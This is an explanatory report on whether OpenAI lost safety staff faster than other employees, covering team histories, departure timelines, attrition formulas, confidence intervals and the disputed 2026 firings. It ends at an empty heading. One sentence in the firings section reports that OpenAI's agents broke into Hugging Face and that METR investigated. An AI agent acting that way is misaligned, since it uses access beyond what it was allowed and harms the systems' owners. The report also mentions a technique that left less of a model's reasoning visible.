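# Did OpenAI lose safety staff faster than other staff and senior leaders?

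## OpenAI's safety teams and the departures in dispute

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, believing that a nonprofit would be the most trustworthy kind of organization to build and guard artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. The company defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Its stated mission, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. It grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a newsletter article on one of the departures.

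OpenAI was founded partly because of worry about what AGI might do, so outsiders notice when its safety staff leave. Many left from early 2024 onward, as did many executives who had nothing to do with safety. In much of the public argument, the question of whether many safety staff left is mixed up with whether they left faster than everyone else.

### The safety teams

Safety work at OpenAI has moved between teams several times since 2023, and five team names recur in the arguments about departures.

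OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend.) According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team had four years to find ways to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a safety researcher, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then scale up its work, as The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* explains. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into other research groups, Fortune (2024) reported.

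Safety Systems works on guardrails, testing and misuse prevention for models that OpenAI already sells or is about to release. In December 2023, OpenAI gave up looking for a successor to Dave Willner, its head of trust and safety, who had stepped down that July. It replaced his division with Safety Systems and two teams it had already announced, Superalignment and Preparedness (Techyes, *OpenAI split its trust and safety team*, 2023, citing The Information). Lilian Weng ran Safety Systems until 2024 and Johannes Heidecke until July 2026, when Saachi Jain became interim head. It is the only one of the five teams that everyone agrees still exists.

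OpenAI's Preparedness team dates from October 2023 and measured whether new models could help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* lists the dangers it was to track: personalised persuasion; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI systems that copy themselves and adapt without human help. Aleksander Madry led the team at first, and OpenAI took him off senior safety work in July 2024. Whether the team still exists is in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had shut it down at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, in a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The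 Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams now hold responsibility for those three areas, so they disagree partly about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher with six years at the company, led AGI Readiness. He advised executives and the board on whether OpenAI and the world were ready to develop and govern increasingly capable AI, and when he left he said that neither was. OpenAI disbanded the team when he resigned in October 2024. Its economists moved under the new chief economist, and its other members went to various teams. Brundage handed some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was then building Mission Alignment, a team meant to hold the company to its stated mission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment.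 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026, after 16 months, and gave Achiam the title of "chief futurist".

When OpenAI dissolves a team, its members do not necessarily leave. Some Superalignment researchers stayed on in other groups, and Achiam stayed for five months after OpenAI dissolved his team. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, said in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that other teams now do some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do. He also put the number of people working on safety at about 200, according to Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. That figure covers all safety staff, including those who work on guardrails, evaluations, investigations and the written rules for how models should behave. The AGI safety staff, who worked on long-term risks, numbered about 30 by the count of Daniel Kokotajlo,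 a governance researcher who quit in April 2024.

### The November 2023 letter

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed an open letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, most of the staff threatened to quit otherwise. Altman was back within five days, according to Fortune (2025), and most of the old board left.

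The signatures matter here because they form a dated, nearly complete list of staff, and anyone can check later who on it is still at the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* pointed out in May 2024 that Leike, Kokotajlo, the Superalignment researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe all appear not to have signed. All four had left by then, so a count based on the list would probably miss their departures.

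### Departures from May 2024 to October 2026

- May 2024: Sutskever and Leike resign, one straight after the other, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI dissolves Superalignment the same week.
- August 2024: John Schulman, a cofounder who worked on alignment, leaves for the rival firm Anthropic. Fortune (2024) also noted the exit of Peter Deng, vice president of consumer product.
- September 25, 2024: Mira Murati (chief technology officer), Bob McGrew (chief research officer) and Barret Zoph (a vice president of research) announce their exits on one day, as Hetzner reported in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (2024).
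- October and November 2024: Brundage resigns, an exit covered by Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. Weng follows.
- Late 2025: Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, leaves, according to a timeline by Gizmodo.
- February to April 2026: OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment. In April the product chief, the head of the video generator Sora and the chief technology officer for enterprise products leave on a single day, according to The Next Web.
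- July 2026: Fidji Simo, who ran applications, steps down for medical reasons. Achiam and Heidecke leave within days of each other, and OpenAI puts its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese.
- August to September 1, 2026: the head of ethics quits, as reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, and so does the data center chief, in TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*.
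- Late September to early October 2026: OpenAI fires three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. David Robinson, of Safety Systems, resigns.
- October 14, 2026: Sachin Katti, head of infrastructure and computing, announces that he is leaving. His last day is November 15, according to India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026).

A count that starts in May 2024 misses several earlier departures. When Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, Transformer counted them among eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left. The other six had left between February and April, and two of them, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, had reportedly been fired over alleged leaks.

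The dismissals of autumn 2026 are contested too. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information, while Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Whoever is right, the three belong in an attrition rate, which covers everyone who leaves, but not in a count of resignations. Press tallies often confuse the two.

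Press accounts also inflate rank. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* called Robinson the head of OpenAI's safety department, and Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* described him as the leader of Safety Systems. But Heidecke held that post until July, and then Jain did. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson as saying that he led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with each major launch. That is a senior job, but a smaller one than leading Safety Systems.

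### Two readings of the same departures

Some observers think OpenAI has lost an unusual number of safety staff. By August 2024, Kokotajlo had said that about half of the AGI safety staff had left within a few months. Fortune (2024) reported his claim and named several who had left. OpenAI has dissolved Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, and all their leaders have since left the company. Gizmodo compared running safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that cannot keep a drummer. Robinson wrote in his essay on leaving that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues".

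Others see the departures as ordinary turnover at the top of a fast-growing, closely watched company. Only three of the 11 founders were left by September 2024, and the three executives who announced their exits that month ran technology and research in general. Altman told staff that such an abrupt change was not natural, "but we are not a normal company", and described the exits as amicable and uncoordinated. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has argued that every departure gets exceptional scrutiny because the company is in the spotlight, a remark that IT之家's *入职约 1 年* repeated when Katti left. People who hold this view also say that most staff below the top stayed. Platformer judged in June 2024 that most employees seemed content and that jobs at OpenAI were still highly sought after. This was one journalist's impression rather than a count, but it is consistent with OpenAI hiring by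 the hundred. Even Gizmodo's *OpenAI staffers responsible for safety are jumping ship*, a running 2024 list of safety staff who left, said that OpenAI still had a lot of people working on safety.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the people giving them are mostly measuring departures against different totals. If Kokotajlo's claim is taken at face value, as roughly 15 people out of 30, the AGI safety staff lost 50%. The same 15 people would be under 8% of the roughly 200 safety staff whom Kolter counted, although his figure is from a later date, so this comparison is only an illustration. They would be about 2% of the 770 employees OpenAI had in November 2023. Even if all the AGI safety staff had left, the retention rate for the whole company would barely have changed. Half of them could therefore have left within months while nearly everyone at OpenAI stayed.

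The answer also depends on the period chosen. Kokotajlo was describing several months of 2024, when the Superalignment team was breaking up. The case for general turnover rests largely on 2026, when the heads of revenue, operations and marketing all left their posts. An average over the whole period would obscure the burst of departures in 2024, while a figure for those months alone provides little evidence about the next two years.

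Mint's list of prominent people who left OpenAI in 2026 has eleven names, including Robinson's. Seven of them had no safety role and ran areas such as sales, marketing and robotics. The other four (Robinson, Heidecke, Achiam and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics) worked on safety or ethics. The majority from outside safety supports the argument that turnover was general. But four in eleven is 36%, while 200 safety staff would have been only about 12% of the company even at its size in late 2024, which supports the argument that safety staff left faster. Neither comparison proves much, since Mint chose the names for their prominence and the 12% covers staff of every rank, not just leaders.

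Growth can also make turnover look higher than it is. Obsolete wrote in October 2024 that the people OpenAI had claimed to be "nothing without" a year earlier were by then "mostly different". That would have been true even if nobody had left, because a company that grows from 770 employees to 1,700 is more than half newcomers.

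## What counts as a disproportionate loss

People who call OpenAI's loss of safety staff disproportionate can mean at least three things, and a group's losses can be disproportionate in one sense but not another.

- The all-staff standard: safety staff had a higher attrition rate than everyone else at the company.
- The peer standard: safety staff had a higher attrition rate than colleagues of similar seniority and tenure (time at the company).
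- The capacity standard: safety teams lost a larger share of their ability to do their work than other teams did, even after counting the people who replaced the leavers.

### A small invented firm

Imagine a firm of 300 people, 30 of whom work on safety. Over one year 45 people leave.

| | Safety staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | 8 of 20 left (40%) | 12 of 30 left (40%) |
| Junior | 1 of 10 left (10%) | 24 of 240 left (10%) |
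| Total | 9 of 30 left (30%) | 36 of 270 left (13.3%) |

Safety staff left at more than twice the rate of everyone else, so their losses were disproportionate by the all-staff standard. The losses were not disproportionate by the peer standard, because senior and junior safety staff each left at the same rate as other staff at their level. The whole gap arises because two-thirds of the safety staff are senior, compared with one-ninth of everyone else, and senior people in this firm leave four times as often as junior ones.

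An all-staff comparison can also miss a disproportionate loss. Suppose all 30 safety staff were junior and four of them left. Their attrition rate would be 13.3%, the same as for all other staff, but a third higher than the 10% for other junior staff.

Tenure can mislead in the same way. If most of a team joined in one hiring wave, their shares may vest at about the same time, and several people may then leave together for reasons unrelated to the team's work.

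For a team with many levels of seniority, it's easier to calculate how many people would have left if each level had left at the same rate as its peers. For example, if 40% of senior peers and 10% of junior peers left, a team of 20 senior and 10 junior people would be expected to lose nine. If nine actually left, the ratio of actual to expected leavers is 1.

The all-staff standard is still useful. The invented firm did lose 30% of its safety staff in a year, which matters to anyone who wants to know how many remain. The peer standard matters more to someone who suspects that the safety role itself contributed to the losses.

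### The formulas

The attrition rate is the share of the starting cohort that left. For the safety staff, that is 9 of 30, or 30%, so the retention rate is 70%.

The rate ratio is one attrition rate divided by the other: 30% ÷ 13.3% = 2.25.

The difference in rates is 30% − 13.3% = 16.7 percentage points. In a team of 30, that is five more people than the four it would have lost at everyone else's rate. The difference is worth giving alongside the ratio because 2% is also double 1%, but that difference is one person in a hundred.

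Comparing periods of different lengths requires a yearly rate:

yearly attrition rate = 1 − (retention rate)^(12 ÷ months)

If a group loses 36% of its members in 24 months, its retention rate over that period is 0.64. The exponent is 12 ÷ 24, or one half, so the yearly retention rate is the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8, and the yearly attrition rate is 20%. Halving 36% would give 18%, which is too low because the second year's leavers come from a smaller group (20 out of 100 people leave in the first year, then 16 out of the remaining 80).

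This conversion assumes that people leave at a steady rate, so it works badly for a burst of departures. A team that loses half its members in six months has a yearly rate of 75% by the formula, but if nobody else leaves that year, it will have lost only 50%. Kokotajlo's figure for the AGI safety staff describes such a burst, so the conversion is unsuitable for it.

The length of the period also affects the rate ratio. If the invented firm kept its yearly rates of 30% and 13.3% for five years, with no change in seniority, 83% of the original safety staff and 51% of everyone else would have left. The ratio would be 2.25 after one year but about 1.6 after five. Over a long enough period nearly everyone leaves, so the ratio approaches 1.

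### Why a cohort is better than current headcount

Dividing the number of leavers by the current number of staff is a common shortcut, but hiring distorts the result. Suppose the invented safety team, which started the year with 30 members and lost nine, also hired 15. It would end the year with 36 members, and the shortcut would give 9 ÷ 36, or 25%. With no hiring it would end with 21, and the shortcut would give 43%. The correct figure is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%, in both cases. This error can be large at a company that more than doubled in size, as OpenAI did.

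Another problem is that lists of leavers often include people who joined after the start date, so the calculation counts them as leavers but not among the staff who could have left. A cohort avoids this because every leaver it counts was on the original list. However, it leaves out later hires and anyone else missing from that list, as Leike and Kokotajlo apparently were from the November 2023 letter.

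### How uncertain a group of 30 is

In a team of 30, each departure raises the attrition rate by 3.3 percentage points, so one family move or unusually good job offer can make a visible difference. Even with a complete staff list, chance affects who leaves in a given year. A confidence interval accounts for this by giving a range of rate ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data.

The usual method works with logarithms, because on a logarithmic scale a halving and a doubling are equally far from 1. For the invented firm it goes like this:

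1. Take the natural logarithm of the rate ratio: ln(2.25) = 0.811.
2. Work out its standard error from the leavers and the total in each group: √(1/9 − 1/30 + 1/36 − 1/270) = 0.319.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way for a 95% interval: 0.811 ± 0.626, or 0.185 to 1.436.
4. Undo the logarithm: the interval runs from 1.2 to 4.2.

So the safety staff probably did have the higher underlying rate, but the data are consistent with anything from slightly higher to four times as high. About three-quarters of the variance under the square root comes from the safety team, so more data on the other employees would barely narrow the interval. Even if we knew their rate exactly, the interval would still run from 1.3 to 3.9.

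The peer standard is harder to test because it splits a small group into smaller ones. Among senior staff, 8 of 20 safety staff left, compared with 12 of 30 others. The ratio of the two rates is exactly 1, but its interval runs from 0.5 to 2.0, so the underlying rate for senior safety staff could have been anywhere from half to double that of their peers. A ratio near 1 in a group this small is therefore weak evidence that the two rates are equal.

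The intervals should probably be wider still, because the method assumes that people leave independently of one another, and they often don't. *Collective turnover*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 159 studies, found evidence that turnover is contagious. If one resignation prompts three more, those four departures provide less information than four independent ones would. The method is also only approximate for small counts, and it fails when a group has no leavers.

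### Choices that can change the answer

With numbers this small, the result can depend as much on definitions as on how many people left. The most important choice is who counts as safety staff. Suppose another 60 people in the invented firm work on safeguards for its products, and six of them left. Counting them as safety staff gives that group 15 leavers out of 90, against 30 out of 210 for everyone else, and the rate ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.17.

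Any definition of safety staff should be based on the jobs people held at the start date. Otherwise, a researcher who leaves with a public warning about AI risk is likely to be counted as safety staff because of that warning, while a colleague with the same job who stays and keeps quiet is not counted.

Seniority also needs to be measured carefully, because titles vary between teams and the press can inflate them, as it did with Robinson's. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) dealt with a similar problem in *Team-specific capital and innovation*, a study of American inventors who lost a collaborator. They ranked people by their earnings three years before the loss, so nothing that happened afterwards could affect the ranking. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI's employees earn, but they can at least use the titles people held when the cohort began.

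An attrition rate includes dismissals, unlike a count of resignations, and this can also change the answer. Suppose the invented firm had fired two of its nine safety leavers, while all the other leavers had resigned. Counting only resignations would give a ratio of 1.75, with an interval from 0.85 to 3.6. That interval includes 1, so leaving out two people would turn a fairly clear difference into an unclear one. It therefore makes sense to publish both figures.

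Someone in a safety-team cohort who moves to a product team should stay in that cohort and count as retained. If a company dissolves a safety team and reassigns everyone, the attrition rate is therefore zero even though the team no longer exists. That loss shows up only under the capacity standard.

Some people belong to both groups in a comparison. Sutskever, for example, could count as either a safety leader or a founder. Counting someone in both groups pulls the ratio towards 1. In the invented firm, comparing safety staff with all 300 employees, including the safety staff, gives 2.0 instead of 2.25. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022), a study of German inventors who lost a collaborator, dropped 175 people from both the affected group and the comparison group because they belonged to both. That study had thousands of inventors, but a list of a dozen leaders is too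 short to drop people from, so it's better to assign each person once, by main job, and then check whether the answer changes if the doubtful cases move to the other group.

The last choice is the period, which can easily bias the result by accident. Suppose a team loses one person a quarter on average, purely at random. The chance of four or more departures in a given quarter is about 2%, but the chance of this happening in at least one of the 12 quarters over three years is about 21%. Someone who picks out the worst quarter and then calculates its attrition rate will therefore find something alarming in about one in five such teams, even though their underlying rate is steady. Using a start date fixed for some other reason, such as the date of a staff list, removes most of this problem. If there is no such date, one can report several periods and check whether the gap persists.

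### Measuring lost capacity

Attrition rates count all leavers equally and exclude replacements. *All Turnover Is Not Created Equal* argues that they may therefore measure the damage poorly. It proposes a measure of "capacity" based on who leaves, when, from which positions, and how able the remaining and incoming staff are. *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?* lists five factors: the leavers' skill, how close together they leave, the positions they held, the skill of those who stay, and the skill of the newcomers.

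Suppose a senior person in the invented firm does twice the work of a junior one. The safety team starts with 50 units of capacity and loses 17, or 34%. It then hires nine juniors, which brings headcount back to 30 but capacity only to 42 units, 16% below where it began. If the rest of the firm replaced every leaver with someone of the same level, it would have lost no capacity. The safety team would then meet the capacity standard but still fail the peer standard.

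Across ordinary companies, the average link between turnover and performance is weak. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) pooled 157 results from 48 samples and found a correlation of −0.03, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation was −0.08 for managers and −0.12 when the studies measured quality and safety (in the everyday industrial sense). Even −0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in performance. *Collective turnover*, the larger meta-analysis, also found a negative link overall, and a stronger one when managers leave.

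The average may be weak partly because the people who leave are often not the best performers. *Do Good or Poor Performers Leave* (1987), a meta-analysis of 24 studies with 7,717 people, found a correlation of −0.28 between performance and leaving, so good performers left less often. Some turnover can therefore help a company, although Zubanov, in *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover*, found that the costs exceeded the benefits in both retail firms he examined. The average from ordinary companies probably understates the loss to a safety team when its founders and lead researchers leave, because those departures don't fit the usual pattern.

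Studies of scientists and inventors come closer to the case of a research team. Many use unexpected deaths because these, unlike resignations, are unlikely to result from trouble in the team. Jaravel and colleagues followed the co-inventors of 4,714 American inventors who died at 60 or younger, and compared them with the co-inventors of similar people who had not died. After eight years, the survivors' patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower than it would otherwise have been. The loss was greater when the dead inventor was senior or had worked closely with the survivor. Colleagues at the same firm who had never invented anything with the dead person patented slightly more. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) found a lasting fall of 5% to 8% in the quality-adjusted publications of people who had worked with one of 112 eminent scientists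 who died.

Employers can repair some of the damage from losing someone. Poege and colleagues studied 845 inventor deaths in Germany and found that the surviving collaborators' patents fell by about 2%. The fall was about 5% for collaborators at other employers and roughly zero for those at the dead inventor's employer. Collaborators at the same employer were also more likely to be promoted in the following year, mainly when the dead inventor had held a senior post. Poege and colleagues think that employers gave these people more resources and better terms because they needed to fill the gap quickly. So an internal successor may preserve much of a team's output, at least when the team loses one person at a time.

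Losing many people at once looks worse. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) measured how the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists affected scientific output. Losing 10% of human capital (roughly, the scientists' combined expertise) cut output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted. Wartime bombing that destroyed 10% of physical capital cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that loss did not persist. Dismissing star scientists did the most harm, because stars attract other good scientists. Waldinger's estimates include the work the dismissed scientists would have done themselves, which the studies of surviving collaborators leave out.

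The broad patterns in these studies are more useful for judging losses from an AI company's safety team than the percentages, which don't carry over. None of the studies looked at an AI lab, and nobody can count a safety team's output in patents, especially when part of its job is to advise executives or argue against a release. Losses probably hurt more when the people leaving are senior, when they worked closely together and when they go at about the same time. Jaravel and colleagues found that collaborations become more valuable as people work together, so breaking up a team may destroy some of that value even if every member stays at the company.

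Deaths are also an imperfect model for resignations, because a researcher who moves to another lab can still publish work that former colleagues can read. The wider field may even gain from a departure. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after an eminent life scientist died, collaborators published less in the scientist's field but outsiders published markedly more, and the outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Such a gain would do little for the company the researcher left, which still needs people inside to test its unreleased models.

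## How many safety staff left, by insider and press counts

The most widely repeated figure for OpenAI's safety losses comes from Kokotajlo. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a Fortune article published that August, reported his estimate that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. That means about 14 people, or 47%, had left. Kokotajlo described a slow, steady and unorganized exodus over 2024: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

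Both numbers are rounded, which matters in a group this small. If each could be off by two, the attrition rate could be anywhere from 36% (18 of 28 remaining) to 56% (14 of 32 remaining). The period is also vague, since Goldman's "the past several months" could mean anything from all of 2024 to just the time since spring.

Kokotajlo quit in April 2024, before most of the exits he described. (Some reposts of the article wrongly say 2023.) He had worked at OpenAI since 2022 and told Fortune that he still had friends there working on AGI safety. He could plausibly have known everyone in a group of 30, and his friends could have told him who left after he did. So his account was probably an informed insider's recollection, not based on staff records. He was also a public critic of the company, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

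OpenAI didn't respond before Fortune published the article. In a statement added the next day, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate" about risks, but neither confirmed nor disputed the numbers. Business Insider could not confirm them. OpenAI's silence on the numbers is weak evidence either way, since companies seldom discuss the size of individual teams.

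Some retellings changed Kokotajlo's claim. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, the forum version of Obsolete's article, changed "nearly half" to "more than half". Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* applied the count to the Superalignment team, which had about 20 members in 2023 and no longer existed by August 2024. Kokotajlo was talking about a wider group, and he said some who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

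### Checking the count against names

Goldman named ten people who had left, but she did not attribute the list to Kokotajlo, who may have had others in mind. Two were Sutskever and Leike. The other eight, who left later, were Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, John Schulman, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu.

Transformer had listed eight safety-minded people who had left by May. Six of them are missing from Goldman's list: Kokotajlo himself, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, O'Keefe, the Superalignment researcher William Saunders and the alignment researcher Ryan Lowe. Together, the two lists name 16 different people, slightly more than the 14 that Kokotajlo's figures imply.

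The small excess is easy to explain, since O'Keefe worked on policy and might not count as AGI safety staff, and Kokotajlo may have left himself out. If all 16 belonged to the group and 16 others remained, the group would have lost half of its 32 members. The names therefore support Kokotajlo's count of leavers fairly well.

His count of the people who stayed is much harder to check, because nobody has published their names. If he had forgotten six colleagues who were still doing AGI safety work, the rate would be 14 out of 36, or 39%, which is still a heavy loss for a few months. With 14 leavers, the group would have needed 140 members for the rate to fall to 10%.

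### Ten people on a grants announcement

Transformer also tracked something closer to a cohort, the people credited in OpenAI's December 2023 announcement of grants for alignment research. Excluding those in administrative and communications roles, there were ten. By May 17, 2024, about five months later, seven had left OpenAI and only Burns, Madry and Nat McAleese remained. Burns is on Goldman's list, so at least eight had left by late August.

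OpenAI wrote this list before the departures, so nobody could have added a name because that person had just quit. But Transformer chose this post in May, after several people on it had already left, and a different document from the same month might have given a very different result.

Announcements also tend to credit the people who lead a program or represent it in public. The ten included both heads of Superalignment and Madry, who led a different team, Preparedness. Seven of the people Goldman named (everyone except Sutskever, Leike and Burns) were still at OpenAI when Transformer did its count, and none of them is among the ten. Adding those seven to the ten would lower the share who had left to 7 of 17, or 41%. This shows how much the result depends on whose names were on one web page, though 41% isn't a better estimate, since the seven added are all people who left later.

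Transformer's rate also depends on which roles it counted. It left out eight of the 18 people credited in OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*. If all eight stayed, the rate for the full list would be 39%. Leaving them out is reasonable, because someone who handled publicity for a grants program isn't safety staff. But by the same reasoning, two of the seven leavers are doubtful, since Chris Clark ran nonprofit and strategic initiatives and Sherry Lachman ran social impact. Without those two, the rate is five out of eight, or 63%.

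The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also tried to estimate the losses that month, in *OpenAI Exodus*. He said there was no full list of OpenAI's safety staff, so he compared seven leavers with the roughly 20 people who, according to Leike, were on Superalignment. "This seems like rather a lot", he wrote. Seven out of 20 would be about 35%, but Kokotajlo worked on governance, and Transformer described Lowe only as an alignment researcher. The other five were definitely on the team and make up about 25% of it.

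In one week of May 2024, the same handful of departures could support a figure of 25% or 70%. All of these figures suggest a serious loss among people working on long-term risk, but none is precise enough to use in a rate ratio without a wide margin of error. They also can't independently confirm one another, because they all count Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and Saunders among the leavers.

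### Three sizes for the safety staff

Three published figures for the number of safety staff differ by a factor of almost seven.

| Size | Who gave it, and when | Who it includes |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | Kokotajlo, August 2024 | People who had worked on AGI safety before the exits of 2024 |
| Over 80 | Lilian Weng, November 2024 | The Safety Systems team, which she was about to leave |
| About 200 | Zico Kolter, May 2026 | Safety Systems, Preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations |

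The counts in the table cover different groups, so they don't show how one group grew. Kokotajlo's 30 included Superalignment researchers, who were not in Safety Systems, the team Weng counted. Kolter's figure covers Weng's team and several others. The increase from 80 to 200 therefore reflects the added teams as well as any hiring, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

The largest figure comes from *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a one-paragraph item in Lopatto and Field's live coverage of the Musk trial for The Verge. It lists Safety Systems, Preparedness, an alignment team that helps train models to "align with human values", a model policy team that writes OpenAI's Model Spec, and other teams that carry out investigations.

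The alignment team is the hardest to classify, because training a model to follow human values could mean research on future systems far more capable than people or improving how the next chatbot behaves. Kolter said that other teams now do some of the dissolved teams' research, so some of the 200 must do the kind of work that Kokotajlo's 30 did, but the item doesn't give a number.

Each man also had a reason to prefer his definition. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board and was testifying in a lawsuit against the company, where a large safety staff would look reassuring. Kokotajlo believed that OpenAI was neglecting the long-term risks of AGI, and counting everyone who filters harmful chatbot answers would have been little help in judging that. Neither definition is wrong, but dividing Kokotajlo's number of leavers by Kolter's total would not give a meaningful departure rate, because the two figures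 cover different groups.

Even Kolter's figure may already be out of date. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety with research under one vice president in July 2026. A researcher who spends half the week improving a model and half testing it could now be counted as either safety or research staff. If OpenAI later gave a figure of 150 or 300, it would be hard to tell whether people had left, joined or just changed category.

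### The dismissals and resignation of autumn 2026

Recent evidence is mostly about individual exits. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

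On September 1 the news site The Information had claimed that a new technique made Astra, OpenAI's newest model, more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Greenblatt had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. About a week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

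OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. It said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quoted the company's statement of October 9, which referred to "a thorough investigation". The statement did not describe the information they had mishandled.

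All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. They were told different things about why they had lost their jobs:

- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He said that OpenAI told him, without details or anything in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
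- Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, but said that he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets first.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

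The three fired researchers said in an open letter that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Mowshowitz replied that the company would say so whether or not it meant it (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). He was inclined to believe the researchers, but accepted that an employer may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal in public.

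It's hard to judge who is right without knowing what OpenAI's investigators found, but all three departures count towards attrition either way. The three lost their jobs on the same day after one investigation, so their departures are closer to a single event than to three separate decisions to leave. Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI in 2025 or later, so neither could have been among Kokotajlo's 30 or on a staff list from November 2023.

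Robinson resigned at about the same time. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", Mint reported. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Whether Robinson counts as safety staff may depend on the cohort's start date. He joined in 2023 as head of policy planning and moved to Safety Systems in 2024, according to Mint, so a cohort based on jobs in November 2023 might put him under policy.

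Korbak, Balesni, Wang and Robinson make up 2% of the roughly 200 people Kolter counted five months earlier. That would be an implausibly low attrition rate for a technology company, but it is only a minimum because it covers only the exits that made the news. At a yearly attrition rate of 10%, a figure picked only for illustration, a group of 200 would lose about eight people in five months. Four publicized exits are compatible with eight total departures, and just as compatible with 30.

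Kokotajlo's figure is more than two years old, so it can't show whether the losses among AGI safety staff continued at that pace, slowed or stopped. No similar count for a later date has turned up in the coverage of the 2026 departures. The closest is a tally on the forum LessWrong that follows the staff of November 2023, but it starts from a different list.

### Why some leavers are easier to find

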